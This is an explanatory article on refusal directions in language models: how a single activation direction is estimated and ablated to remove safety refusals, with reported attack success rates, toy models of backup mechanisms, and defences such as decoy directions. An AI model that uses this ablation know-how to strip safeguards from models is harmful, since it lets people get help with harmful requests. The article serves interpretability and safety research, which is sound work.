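# When refusal survives the removal of its main direction: distributed and localised safety representations in fine-tuned language models

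## Refusal directions and how they are removed

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that suppresses refusal when removed and induces it when added. Researchers find one by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then delete it and count how often the model still refuses. In many open-weight chat models (those whose parameters anyone can download), deleting a single direction removes most refusals. Some models that have had further safety training keep refusing anyway, which could mean that their safety is more robust or only that the deletion didn't target the right direction.

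### The residual stream

Developers make a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. A base model has no habit of refusing, and it may respond to a question with another question. The developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller collection of example answers, or of human judgements about which answer is better. During fine-tuning, the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

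Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding (the list of numbers that encodes it). Every layer adds to this vector twice. Its attention block brings in information from other positions, and its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at the position itself. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out this way of looking at the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

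h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding and every other term is the output of one block. The formula omits a rescaling step that models apply. In GPT-2 small, an early, much-studied model, the vector has 768 entries (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026).

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract a vector from it at any point and then run the rest of the network. Later blocks compute their outputs from the altered stream, so a deletion in one layer also changes what the following layers add.

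Single entries of the vector rarely mean anything. Much interpretability research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of all possible vectors. If it holds, the projection of an activation onto the direction (how far the vector extends along it) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The evidence is decent for some concepts, since simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations and adding a single direction often has the expected effect. The hypothesis is probably false as a claim about all concepts, since Barez and colleagues list representations that are nonlinear or that spread over several interacting subspaces. They use refusal to illustrate the danger of relying on the hypothesis. A direction that steers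 refusal need not be the only structure that controls it, and both *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describe more than one.

### Estimating a direction and cutting it out

The usual estimate is the difference-in-means direction. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the residual stream over each set at one layer and one token position, and subtracts:

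r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. Directional ablation then takes out of an activation x whatever part of it lies along r̂:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

The dot product r̂·x is the projection, a single number.

If a stream has only two entries, and its activations average (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, r̂·x = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and ablation gives (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12). For the harmless average, the projection is 1.4, and ablation also gives (0.16, −0.12). The averages now coincide because r is the difference between them. However, a harmful request with activation (6, 3) ends up at (2.4, −1.8), and a later layer sensitive to the remaining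 axis could still distinguish it from the shared average.

Unlike ablation, adding the direction (x' = x + r) moves every activation by the same amount. It moves the harmless average, (1, 1), to the harmful average, (4, 5). Subtracting r moves the harmful average back to the harmless one, but it also moves the harmless average to (−2, −3), where activations from neither kind of request normally fall. Ablation changes harmless activations less because it removes only the component each activation already has along r.

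### The thirteen-model experiment

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied both operations to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In a preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team had hypothesised a bottleneck in which many kinds of harmful requests lead to one intermediate feature, which then makes the model produce text in a sort of refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal.

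For each model, the team computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, one for each layer and each token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They kept the vector whose ablation lowered refusal most on a separate validation set, considering only vectors that raised refusal when added and whose ablation left the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded vectors from the last layers because a direction so close to the output may represent only the opening word of a stock refusal, and ablating it would block that word without changing the decision to refuse. A later check on Llama-3 8B Instruct supports their choice, because the model could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked to after the chosen direction was removed.

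The team then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position, so that no later layer could restore it, and gave each model 100 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before the intervention. Ablation lowered the refusal rate in every model, from 95% to 1% in Llama-3 8B Instruct. The team also tested the reverse by adding r at the layer it came from, which made the models refuse ordinary instructions from a set of 100. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that adding the direction had the same effect in all the models it covers.

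Other groups have repeated the ablation with less complete results. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that ablation cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, with no refusals of benign requests before or after. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested the method on four models that write a chain of thought before they answer, using 487 held-out requests and a direction taken from the end of the prompt.

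| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 95% | 1% | Arditi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* |

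The first row and the other four use different definitions of a refusal, so the sizes of the falls are only roughly comparable.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues call their direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

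The ablation result fits the first definition well for these models and requests. The addition result is weaker than the second definition requires. The team added r to an otherwise intact model, so they showed that the direction can trigger refusal when the rest of the model is working. The addition result is also partly a product of how the team selected r, since they considered only vectors that had already raised refusal on validation prompts. The earlier post is better evidence on this point because the team there picked directions only for their power to suppress refusal, then found that the same directions also induced it.

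The direction r can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. If a model had a second route to refusal, adding r could still trigger a refusal even though removing r failed to prevent one. Continued refusal after a properly executed ablation is therefore evidence against r being necessary, but not evidence about whether r is sufficient.

Neither result settles what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it may encode something like "harm" or "danger", and one of their findings gives some support to this. In the four base models they examined, activations on harmful requests already aligned with the direction taken from the corresponding chat model, although base models do not refuse. Fine-tuning seems to have linked refusal to a representation that already existed. They also describe their extraction method as a set of heuristics that is probably not optimal, and the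 paper as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction. So when the same method fails on another model, the method itself may be the reason.

### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and the simplest way to measure it is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues did this and added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The two scores can disagree. One ablated model, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, which counts as no refusal and as safe. Another opened with a standard apology and then supplied the harmful material, so the phrase search wrongly recorded a refusal. On Llama-3 8B, the refusal score after ablation was 1% but the safety score was still 15%, so about one answer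 in seven contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack or intervention, usually as judged by a classifier. It can vary widely with conditions unrelated to the ablation, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Arditi and colleagues made the ablation permanent in the weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and tested the models on 159 requests from the HarmBench test set. Llama-2 70B answered 4.4% of them with its default system prompt and 62.9% without it. The first figure alone would suggest that refusal in Llama-2 70B survives the removal of its main direction. Qwen 7B's rate changed little, from 79.2% with its default prompt to 74.8% without it. The wording of the prompts does not explain the difference between the models, because Qwen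 7B still answered 75.5% of the requests when given the Llama-2 system prompt.

Safety training tends to produce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) attributes over-refusal in Llama-2-chat to what was probably an excess of refusal messages in its training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows how such messages can have this effect. After training on 256 examples containing a bare statement of refusal, Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of a set of safe prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones; with 2,048 such examples, it answered 16%. Its compliance with harmful requests from one test set fell only from 3% to 1%, so nearly all the additional refusals were of harmless prompts. When the examples gave only the reasons for declining, without the statement, the model answered 71% of the safe prompts with the smaller training set and 70% with the larger. A fine-tuned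 model that refuses indiscriminately may well keep refusing after an ablation, and it would look robust if only its responses to harmful requests were measured.

An intervention that removes refusal must also leave the model useful on harmless prompts, because wrecking the model would stop it refusing too. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than one percent on average, though a few fell much further (Qwen 7B went from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems). Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell in every model, by up to 5.9 points. Subtracting the direction did more damage than ablating it. On text that Llama-3 8B had itself generated, its prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

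### A model that still refuses

Two studies of GPT-OSS-20B got very different results from ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the refusal rate fell to 7.0%. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), only 4% of held-out refusals became coherent answers. Ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought removed 88% of refusals in the second study, but only by making the output incoherent. Incoherent output does not easily explain the low refusal rate in the first study, which counted unfinished answers as refusals. The difference must come from how the two groups estimated the direction, ablated it, chose the requests or judged the answers. Any of these could make refusal look concentrated in one study and spread out in the other.

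Refusal can also survive ablation by design. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that reduces the attack success rate of the standard ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85% to 1.8%, while the model still answers benign prompts. The defence freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added decoy parameters, so whatever carried refusal in the original model is presumably still there.

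A model fine-tuned for safety might still refuse harmful requests, while answering harmless ones normally, after researchers ablate the direction they identified as its main refusal direction. The model may already have had a second mechanism for refusal, its later layers may have compensated for the ablation, or the researchers may have ablated the wrong direction. The refusal rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

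## The rival explanations and what each predicts

A network small enough to work out by hand can show where the explanations' predictions differ. Its numbers are arbitrary, and only the pattern of refusals carries over to real models.

### A toy network with two directions

Suppose the residual stream has two directions, u and v, at right angles, so that ablating one doesn't change the amount along the other. On a harmful prompt, the early layers write some amount along u, v or both, and a later layer may write more. The network adds the two amounts to get a refusal score and refuses if the score is above 1. A researcher who knows about u but not v ablates u, and the network still refuses.

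One possible reason is redundancy, meaning that two or more carriers are active in the unaltered model and each can sustain refusal without the others. A carrier is a direction or small subspace that the model's computation uses to control refusal, not just one that differs between harmful and harmless prompts. For example, if the early layers write 2 along u and 2 along v, the score is 4, and either direction alone would keep it above 1.

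Another possible reason is compensation, where the ablation changes what later components write in a way that restores some of the lost effect. This can happen in at least three ways.

With regeneration, the early layers write 2 along u, and a later layer restores the component along u to 2 if it has been reduced. In a clean run (one without any intervention), the component is already 2, so the later layer writes nothing. Regeneration doesn't involve the other direction, v.

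With a backup, the early layers again write 2 along u. The later layer writes 2 along v if the component along u is 1 or below, and otherwise writes nothing.

With a counterweight, the early layers write 3 along u, and a later unit writes 1.5 − 0.5u along v. In a clean run, the unit writes 1.5 − 0.5(3) = 0. Removing u raises its output to 1.5, which is enough for a refusal. The unit follows the same formula in both runs, so u was already suppressing its output before the removal.

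Another possibility is that the researcher removed the wrong direction. Suppose that the early layers write 2 along v and the score depends on v alone. Activations still differ along u between harmful and harmless prompts, which is how she found u, but that difference does not affect the score.

Finally, u and v may be in series. The early layers write 2 along each, and the score is the smaller of the two amounts instead of their sum, so refusal requires both. This arrangement can't explain why refusal survives, because removing either direction brings the score to 0. It belongs in the comparison because, like redundancy, it has two refusal directions, so a list of directions wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

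Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, draw the same contrast with a forest fire, a lightning strike and a dropped match. Each event has the value 1 if it happens and 0 if not. If either lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the fire's value is the larger of their two values. If the fire needs both, its value is the smaller.

The compensating rules must apply only to harmful prompts. If the later unit wrote 2 along v whenever u was low, the network would also refuse harmless requests, since u is already low on those. The unit's response must therefore depend on some sign of harm other than the activation the researcher cut. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar toy model of self-repair, in which the repair depends on the network's original input as well as on the ablated component. A model that compensates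 thus has a second trace of harmfulness, even if only u carried refusal before the ablation. Finding information about harm outside u isn't evidence of redundancy, because compensation requires that information too.

### Six tests

The researcher can cut u at one layer, just after the early layers have written it, or at all layers. She can also run the frozen-downstream test, in which she cuts u while holding the later components' outputs at their clean-run values. If she finds v, she can cut it at all layers, alone or together with u, and she can measure the amount along v in a clean run. The table gives the outcome of each test, with the refusal score in brackets.

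| Version | Clean run | u cut at one layer | u cut at all layers | u cut, downstream frozen | v cut alone | Both cut | v in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | refuses (4) | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | answers (0) | 2 |
| Regeneration | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | answers (0) | answers (0) | refuses (2) | answers (0) | 0 |
| Backup | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | answers (0) | refuses (2) | answers (0) | 0 |
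| Counterweight | refuses (3) | refuses (1.5) | refuses (1.5) | answers (0) | refuses (3) | answers (0) | 0 |
| Missed carrier | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | refuses (2) | answers (0) | answers (0) | 2 |
| Series | refuses (2) | answers (0) | answers (0) | answers (0) | answers (0) | answers (0) | 2 |

Every version except series predicts that refusal will survive a cut at one layer, so that result does little to distinguish them. Cutting u at all layers, as Arditi and colleagues did, also prevents the model from regenerating u. A backup or counterweight can still act because it writes along v, which the ablation doesn't remove. If a model keeps refusing after an all-layer ablation, it hasn't regenerated u, but it may well have compensated in another direction, so the result doesn't show that a second carrier was active all along.

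In the table, only regeneration predicts that refusal survives a cut at one layer but not a cut at all layers. A real model could also produce that pattern without any compensation. Suppose layer 10 writes 2 along u and layer 15 writes another 2, regardless of what layer 10 did. A cut at layer 10 leaves layer 15's contribution in place, while a cut at all layers removes both. The frozen-downstream test separates the two possibilities. When layer 10 is cut and layer 15 is held at its clean output, this model still has 2 along u and refuses. A regenerating model answers, because its later layer wrote nothing along u in the clean run.

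Only the missed-carrier explanation predicts that cutting u makes no difference and that cutting v alone stops refusal. The researcher may also miss the carrier only partly. If the true carrier holds an amount 2, and the cosine between it and the direction the researcher cut is c, then ablation leaves 2(1 − c²) along the carrier. At c = 0.6 that is 1.28, and the model still refuses. At c = 0.8 it is 0.72, and the model answers. A moderately inaccurate estimate of a single carrier can therefore look like a second carrier.

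### What redundancy requires

To establish that u and v are redundant, a researcher must show at least that refusal survives the removal of u alone, survives the removal of v alone, and fails when both are removed. If removing v alone stops refusal, v was necessary and u wasn't a substitute for it. If refusal survives the removal of both, something else is sustaining it.

Causal theorists call this situation overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) follows the standard usage, in which overdetermining causes contribute to an effect but are not necessary for it. Such causes fail the but-for test, which courts often use to decide whether an act caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened without the act. If lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest, then by this test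 neither caused the fire. The definition that Halpern and Hitchcock use allows the effect to depend on the cause under a contingency, and the fire does depend on the lightning if nobody drops a match. Cutting v and then asking whether refusal depends on u applies the same reasoning to the toy network.

A single ablation is a but-for test, so it can miss a cause when another cause would produce the same effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods which ablate one component at a time will systematically miss these redundant causes. The alternative is to ablate combinations of components, but there are quickly too many combinations to test them all. This is easier for refusal if the researcher already has a few candidate directions, but she can only test v jointly with u once she has found v.

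The three results are necessary for redundancy but not sufficient, because the backup and counterweight versions produce the same results. Halpern and Hitchcock explain why with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if Suzy hadn't thrown. A causal model that includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke represents this case the same way as two rocks hitting at once, because in both cases the bottle breaks if either child throws and stays whole if neither does. The model needs another variable, such as whether Billy's rock hit the intact bottle.

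This is called preemption, since Suzy's throw prevents Billy's from having its effect. Backup is preemption in the toy network, and the missing variable is the amount along v in the clean run, which is 2 under redundancy and 0 under backup. The frozen-downstream test provides the same information, because it holds v at its value before the ablation. The clean value of v is informative only once the three cuts have ruled out a missed carrier and series, since it is 2 in those cases too.

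Mueller classifies the known cases where attention heads or layers take over from ablated ones as preemption. He expects ablation to find the active cause but miss the dormant one. This holds when the dormant cause restores only part of the effect. In the toy network, the dormant cause restores all of it, so ablating the active cause, u, doesn't reveal it either.

Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Multiple causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has some measurable effect of its own. This is consistent with redundancy as defined here, because the redundant version of the toy network is additive too. Cutting u lowers its score from 4 to 2, which is still high enough to trigger refusal. A researcher who measured something continuous, such as the log-odds that the model's answer opens with a refusal,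 could therefore see that u mattered even if the model refused as often as before. That would distinguish redundancy from a missed carrier, where the score doesn't change at all, without having to find v. The test could fail if the score levels off, so that a second contribution adds almost nothing to the first, a possibility Mueller describes for pairs of neurons.

All of this applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful prompts through u alone and the other 50 through v alone. Cutting either direction leaves 50 refusals, and cutting both leaves none. No prompt has a backup direction, although the refusal rates alone could be mistaken for partial redundancy. A researcher can avoid this error by counting the prompts that the model still refuses after each cut alone but not after both cuts together. The count here is zero.

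### Direct and total effects

The frozen-downstream test relies on the distinction in causal inference between total and direct effects. The total effect of an intervention includes everything that follows from it. The direct effect is what remains when the intermediate variables are held at the values they had without the intervention. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots. If these two effects were about equal in size, women who took the pill would have clots about as often as women who didn't, even though the pill was causing some of them.

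In the counterweight version, cutting u lowers the score by 3 directly and raises it by 1.5 through v, for a total effect of −1.5. For the backup, the direct effect is −2, the indirect effect is +2 and the total is 0. Under redundancy, the direct and total effects are both −2, because v doesn't respond to the cut. For a missed carrier, both are 0. Compensation is the gap between the total and direct effects, so a researcher can measure it by running the same ablation with and without the freeze.

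The direct effect she measures depends on the values at which she freezes the later components. Pearl distinguishes the natural direct effect, which holds the intermediate variable at the value it would have had without the treatment, from a controlled direct effect, which holds it at some chosen value. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only alongside aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect when aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but it does when aspirin is held at a normal dose.

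The frozen-downstream test measures the natural direct effect. Setting the later outputs to zero would instead measure a controlled direct effect, and could make a redundant network look like a compensating one. Suppose a later layer in a redundant network writes the 2 along v whether or not u is present. Freezing that layer at its clean output leaves v at 2, and the network refuses. Setting the layer to zero removes v as well as u, and the network answers, as a compensating network would.

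The natural direct effect is hard to measure in medicine because it requires knowing how the same patient would have behaved both with and without treatment. It is easier to measure in a neural network because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation. McGrath and colleagues apply the definitions of total and direct effect to transformers. They measure the total effect by letting an ablation propagate through the network, and the direct effect by resetting every other variable to the value it had without the ablation.

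Resetting every variable would freeze too much to test most refusal directions. The toy score reads u directly, but in a real model a direction in the middle layers may affect the output mainly through later layers that read it. If a later layer reads u and writes the refusal, freezing that layer at its output from a refusing run preserves the refusal whatever happens to u. The test would then give u a direct effect of about zero even if u were the only carrier of refusal. McGrath and colleagues found something similar when they ablated early layers, which had large total effects and almost no direct ones. The researcher has to freeze only the components that might be compensating and leave free those that turn u into a refusal. Pearl's path-specific effects generalise the direct effect in this way by letting a change travel along some routes and blocking others. In practice it may be hard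 to separate the two groups of components, and a single layer can belong to both.

The direct and indirect effects of cutting u add up to the total effect when measured on the score, but not when measured by counting refusals. In the backup version, cutting u with v held at 0 turns a refusal into an answer, so the direct effect is −1 refusal. To find the indirect effect, the researcher leaves u intact and sets v to 2, the value it would have after the ablation. The network was already refusing, so the indirect effect is 0. The total effect is also 0, rather than the −1 that the two effects sum to. Pearl shows that the simple sum holds in linear models but not in general, and a refusal threshold isn't linear. A researcher who tested a suspected backup by adding it to an intact model would see no extra refusals and might wrongly dismiss it. She has to test it in the ablated model, where returning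 v to its clean value of 0 makes the refusal disappear.

### Backup or counterweight

None of the six tests distinguishes a backup from a counterweight, but removing u in steps and measuring what each writes along v does. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of u removed, the backup's output along v jumps from 0 to 2 (0, 0, 2, 2 and 2), while the counterweight's rises linearly (0, 0.375, 0.75, 1.125 and 1.5).

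Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat ablations in general as points on such a scale. They write a later unit's contribution as

E = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the upstream signal, γ is a fixed slope, and "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is absent. A negative γ makes the unit a counterweight. If λ is the share of u that remains, the toy counterweight has own = 1.5 and γ = −1.5. An ordinary ablation compares only two points, the clean run and the deletion, and a jump and a straight line can both pass through them.

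A counterweight can also be detectable in the clean run. The toy version writes exactly 0 there only because its two terms cancel. If the unit wrote 1.2 − 0.5u instead, v would be −0.3 before the ablation, and removing v would raise the refusal score from 2.7 to 3. The network would still refuse after losing u, with a score of 1.2. Removing a backup in the clean run would not change the score, because a backup writes nothing until u falls.

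Whether a counterweight differs from a second encoding of refusal depends partly on definitions. The counterweight's constant push of 1.5 towards refusal was present in the clean run, but the opposing term cancelled it. Under the definitions here it is compensation, because v carried nothing before the ablation and cutting v would have made no difference. Someone who cares about where the evidence of harm was stored could reasonably say that the model had a second source of refusal throughout. The distinction between redundancy and compensation matters in practice. After ablation, a redundant network refuses through something that already contributed to its ordinary refusals, which is not true of a network with a counterweight or a backup.

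### Several directions without a spare

A model can have many refusal directions without functional redundancy. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) note that recent studies have found several refusal features in chat models. But when Coalson and Hong ablated one difference-in-means direction, the attack success rate rose sharply in all four models they tested. They conclude that any redundancy the extra features provide isn't functional.

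A series structure fits this result, but simple addition can also produce it. If the early layers write 0.75 along u and 0.75 along v, the score is 1.5 and the network refuses. Removing either direction leaves a score of 0.75, and the network answers. The rule is the same as in the redundant version, but the amounts are smaller.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the possible arrangements as logic gates. An OR gate works if any of its inputs is present, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. They show that breaking parts of a working run can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while restoring parts of a corrupted run can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. In the models they studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, whereas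 AND gates often joined different functions that were both needed. An AND gate for refusal might, for example, combine a signal that the topic is dangerous with a signal that the user is asking for instructions.

Ablating a refusal direction removes it where it is active. Adding one on a harmless prompt is roughly the opposite, so the two tests complement each other. If u and v are both 0 on a harmless prompt, adding 2 along v makes the network refuse in the redundant, backup, counterweight and missed-carrier versions, but has no effect in the series version because u is still 0. Mueller likewise recommends both ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it is normally inactive.

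The amount added has to be within the range the model itself produces. In the network with 0.75 along each direction, adding 2 along v triggers a refusal, but the model never produces that much, and 0.75 wouldn't be enough. Every direction in a set may therefore trigger refusal when added strongly, even if none could sustain refusal alone.

Coalson and Hong also trained models to spread refusal over more directions. In one variant of Llama-3 8B, several of the ten directions they found could trigger refusal when added, but the attack success rate climbed steadily from 0% to 97% as they removed more of them together. They take this to mean that the directions don't work independently. The rate would climb steadily if the directions' effects add up, with more prompts falling below the refusal threshold at each removal, or if different prompts depend on different directions. The steady climb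 doesn't rule out redundancy for some prompts, since the model may still refuse a prompt when any one direction is removed but comply when all ten are.

In the variant that Coalson and Hong trained with their full method, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only to 1%. This doesn't establish their claim that the ten redundantly mediate refusal, because removing all the redundant carriers should stop the refusals. Something outside the ten was sustaining refusal, either all along or in response to the ablation. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds of training may have produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't find.

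## Checking that the ablation did what it was meant to do

Before looking for a backup mechanism, researchers need to rule out a mistake in the experiment. They may have removed a direction taken from a different model, or pushed the activations outside their normal range. They may also have done the ablation correctly but misread the model's answers.

### Carried-over and refitted directions

To test a fine-tuned model, a researcher can reuse the original model's refusal direction or fit a new one on the fine-tuned model's activations. Reusing the direction is quicker, and directions sometimes transfer between differently trained versions of a model. But if fine-tuning has changed the direction that represents refusal, ablating the old direction removes only part of the new one, and the fine-tuned model looks robust.

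In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Arditi and colleagues' search on two chat models and five fine-tuned versions of them. For all five versions, the selected direction came from a different layer, token position or both than the one selected for the original chat model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Layer, original → fine-tuned | Token position counted from the end, original → fine-tuned |
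|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | medicine | 14 → 13 | 1 → 5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | law | 14 → 12 | 1 → 2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | finance | 14 → 12 | 1 → 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | medicine | 31 → 21 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | finance | 31 → 31 | 1 → 5 |

The search keeps only the best-scoring candidate, so a small change in the scores could shift the selected layer by one or two without any real change in how the model refuses. A shift from layer 31 to layer 21 is harder to explain this way.

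A refitted direction isn't always better, though. Chhabra and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in the medical version of Llama-2 by strengthening a direction in its weights. Strengthening the original model's direction reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the refitted direction at the same layer reduced it only to 25%. At the last prompt token, where the model chooses the first word of its answer, the change along the original direction was far more specific to harmful prompts. This experiment added refusal instead of removing it, so it doesn't show which direction a researcher should ablate. She can ablate each in turn and report both results. If refusal survives the old direction's removal but not the new one's, it has come to depend on the new direction instead of the old one.

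In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) refitted the direction after every stage of training. They fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in turn (code, summaries of German text and science questions). Such training erodes refusal, so in some runs they mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 for each task. In the "exposure" runs, the model learned to reproduce the example answers, which were refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to benign ones. In the "distillation" runs, it learned to match the original model's output scores on the same examples.

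After each stage they ablated the model's own direction throughout the residual stream, tested it on 60 held-out harmful prompts, and computed

relative fall = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation) / (refusal rate before ablation)

The table gives the results after the last stage, averaged over three task orders. The cosine is between the refitted direction and the original model's direction.

| Training | Llama: refusal before | Llama: relative fall | Llama: cosine | Mistral: refusal before | Mistral: relative fall | Mistral: cosine |
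|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 97% | 69% | 1 | 72% | 42% | 1 |
| Tasks only | 64% | 65% | 0.89 | 15% | −29% | 0.74 |
| Exposure | 100% | 6% | 0.83 | 99% | 19% | 0.72 |
| Distillation | 98% | 71% | 0.995 | 70% | 32% | 0.98 |
| Both | 95% | 54% | 0.99 | 94% | 30% | 0.96 |

After exposure, ablation removed only 6% of Llama's refusals, or about four in 60, and the figure was the same when one task order was repeated with three random seeds. An outdated direction can't be the reason, because the direction had been refitted. The formula from the toy network gives an idea of the error that reusing the original direction would have caused. At a cosine of 0.72, as in Mistral after exposure, ablating the old direction leaves 1 − 0.72², or about 48%, of whatever lies along the new one.

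However, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always extracted the direction at the same layer and token position, which for Llama was layer 12. If exposure moved the best place to extract the direction, as fine-tuning did in Chhabra and colleagues' models, refitting at layer 12 would give a poor estimate. The refitted direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but a direction can do that without controlling the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that a different direction or extraction layer could explain the surviving refusals, and that distinguishing these possibilities would require layer sweeps and ablations of several directions.

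The ablation was also fairly weak before any fine-tuning. It left the original Llama refusing about 30% of the prompts, whereas Arditi and colleagues got the same model down to 1% with their own prompts and scoring. So if a third of refusals survive ablation in this set-up, that isn't evidence that fine-tuning did anything.

### Zero is not a neutral value

Directional ablation sets an activation's projection onto r̂ to zero. This makes sense if zero means "no refusal", but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that nothing guarantees it. Typical activations are often far from the zero vector, and the projection for an ordinary harmless request may be well above or below zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and they propose that refusal depends on the projection in this way, with a constant that researchers have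 to measure. Their version of ablation replaces the component with a reference value:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·m)

Here m is the mean activation on harmless requests. In the earlier two-entry example, plain ablation sent both the harmful average, (4, 5), and the harmless average, (1, 1), to (0.16, −0.12), where activations for neither kind of request normally fall. The harmless average has a projection of 1.4, so the affine version adds back 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12). Both averages then end up at (1, 1), where the harmless average started.

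The difference hardly matters when the constant is small. Suppose instead that harmless requests project to 20 and harmful ones to 25. Lowering the harmful projections by 5 would make them match the harmless ones, but plain ablation lowers them by 25, and later layers may not process the result normally. If harmless requests project to −25 and harmful ones to −20, setting the projection to zero moves both further towards refusal, so the model would go on refusing.

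Marshall and colleagues tested ten models and found one clear case of the first problem, in Hermes Eagle. This is a recurrent network, which reads text by updating an internal state rather than attending to earlier tokens as a transformer does. Plain ablation made it produce strings of numbers and word fragments. With the reference value added back, it wrote coherent text and no longer refused. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. They give a sample of the incoherent output but no rate of incoherence, so the case doesn't establish how common the problem is. The 13 transformers that Arditi and colleagues ablated mostly kept their general abilities, which suggests that zero was close enough to neutral in those models. A researcher can check a new model by measuring the average projection of harmless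 requests onto the direction before ablating it.

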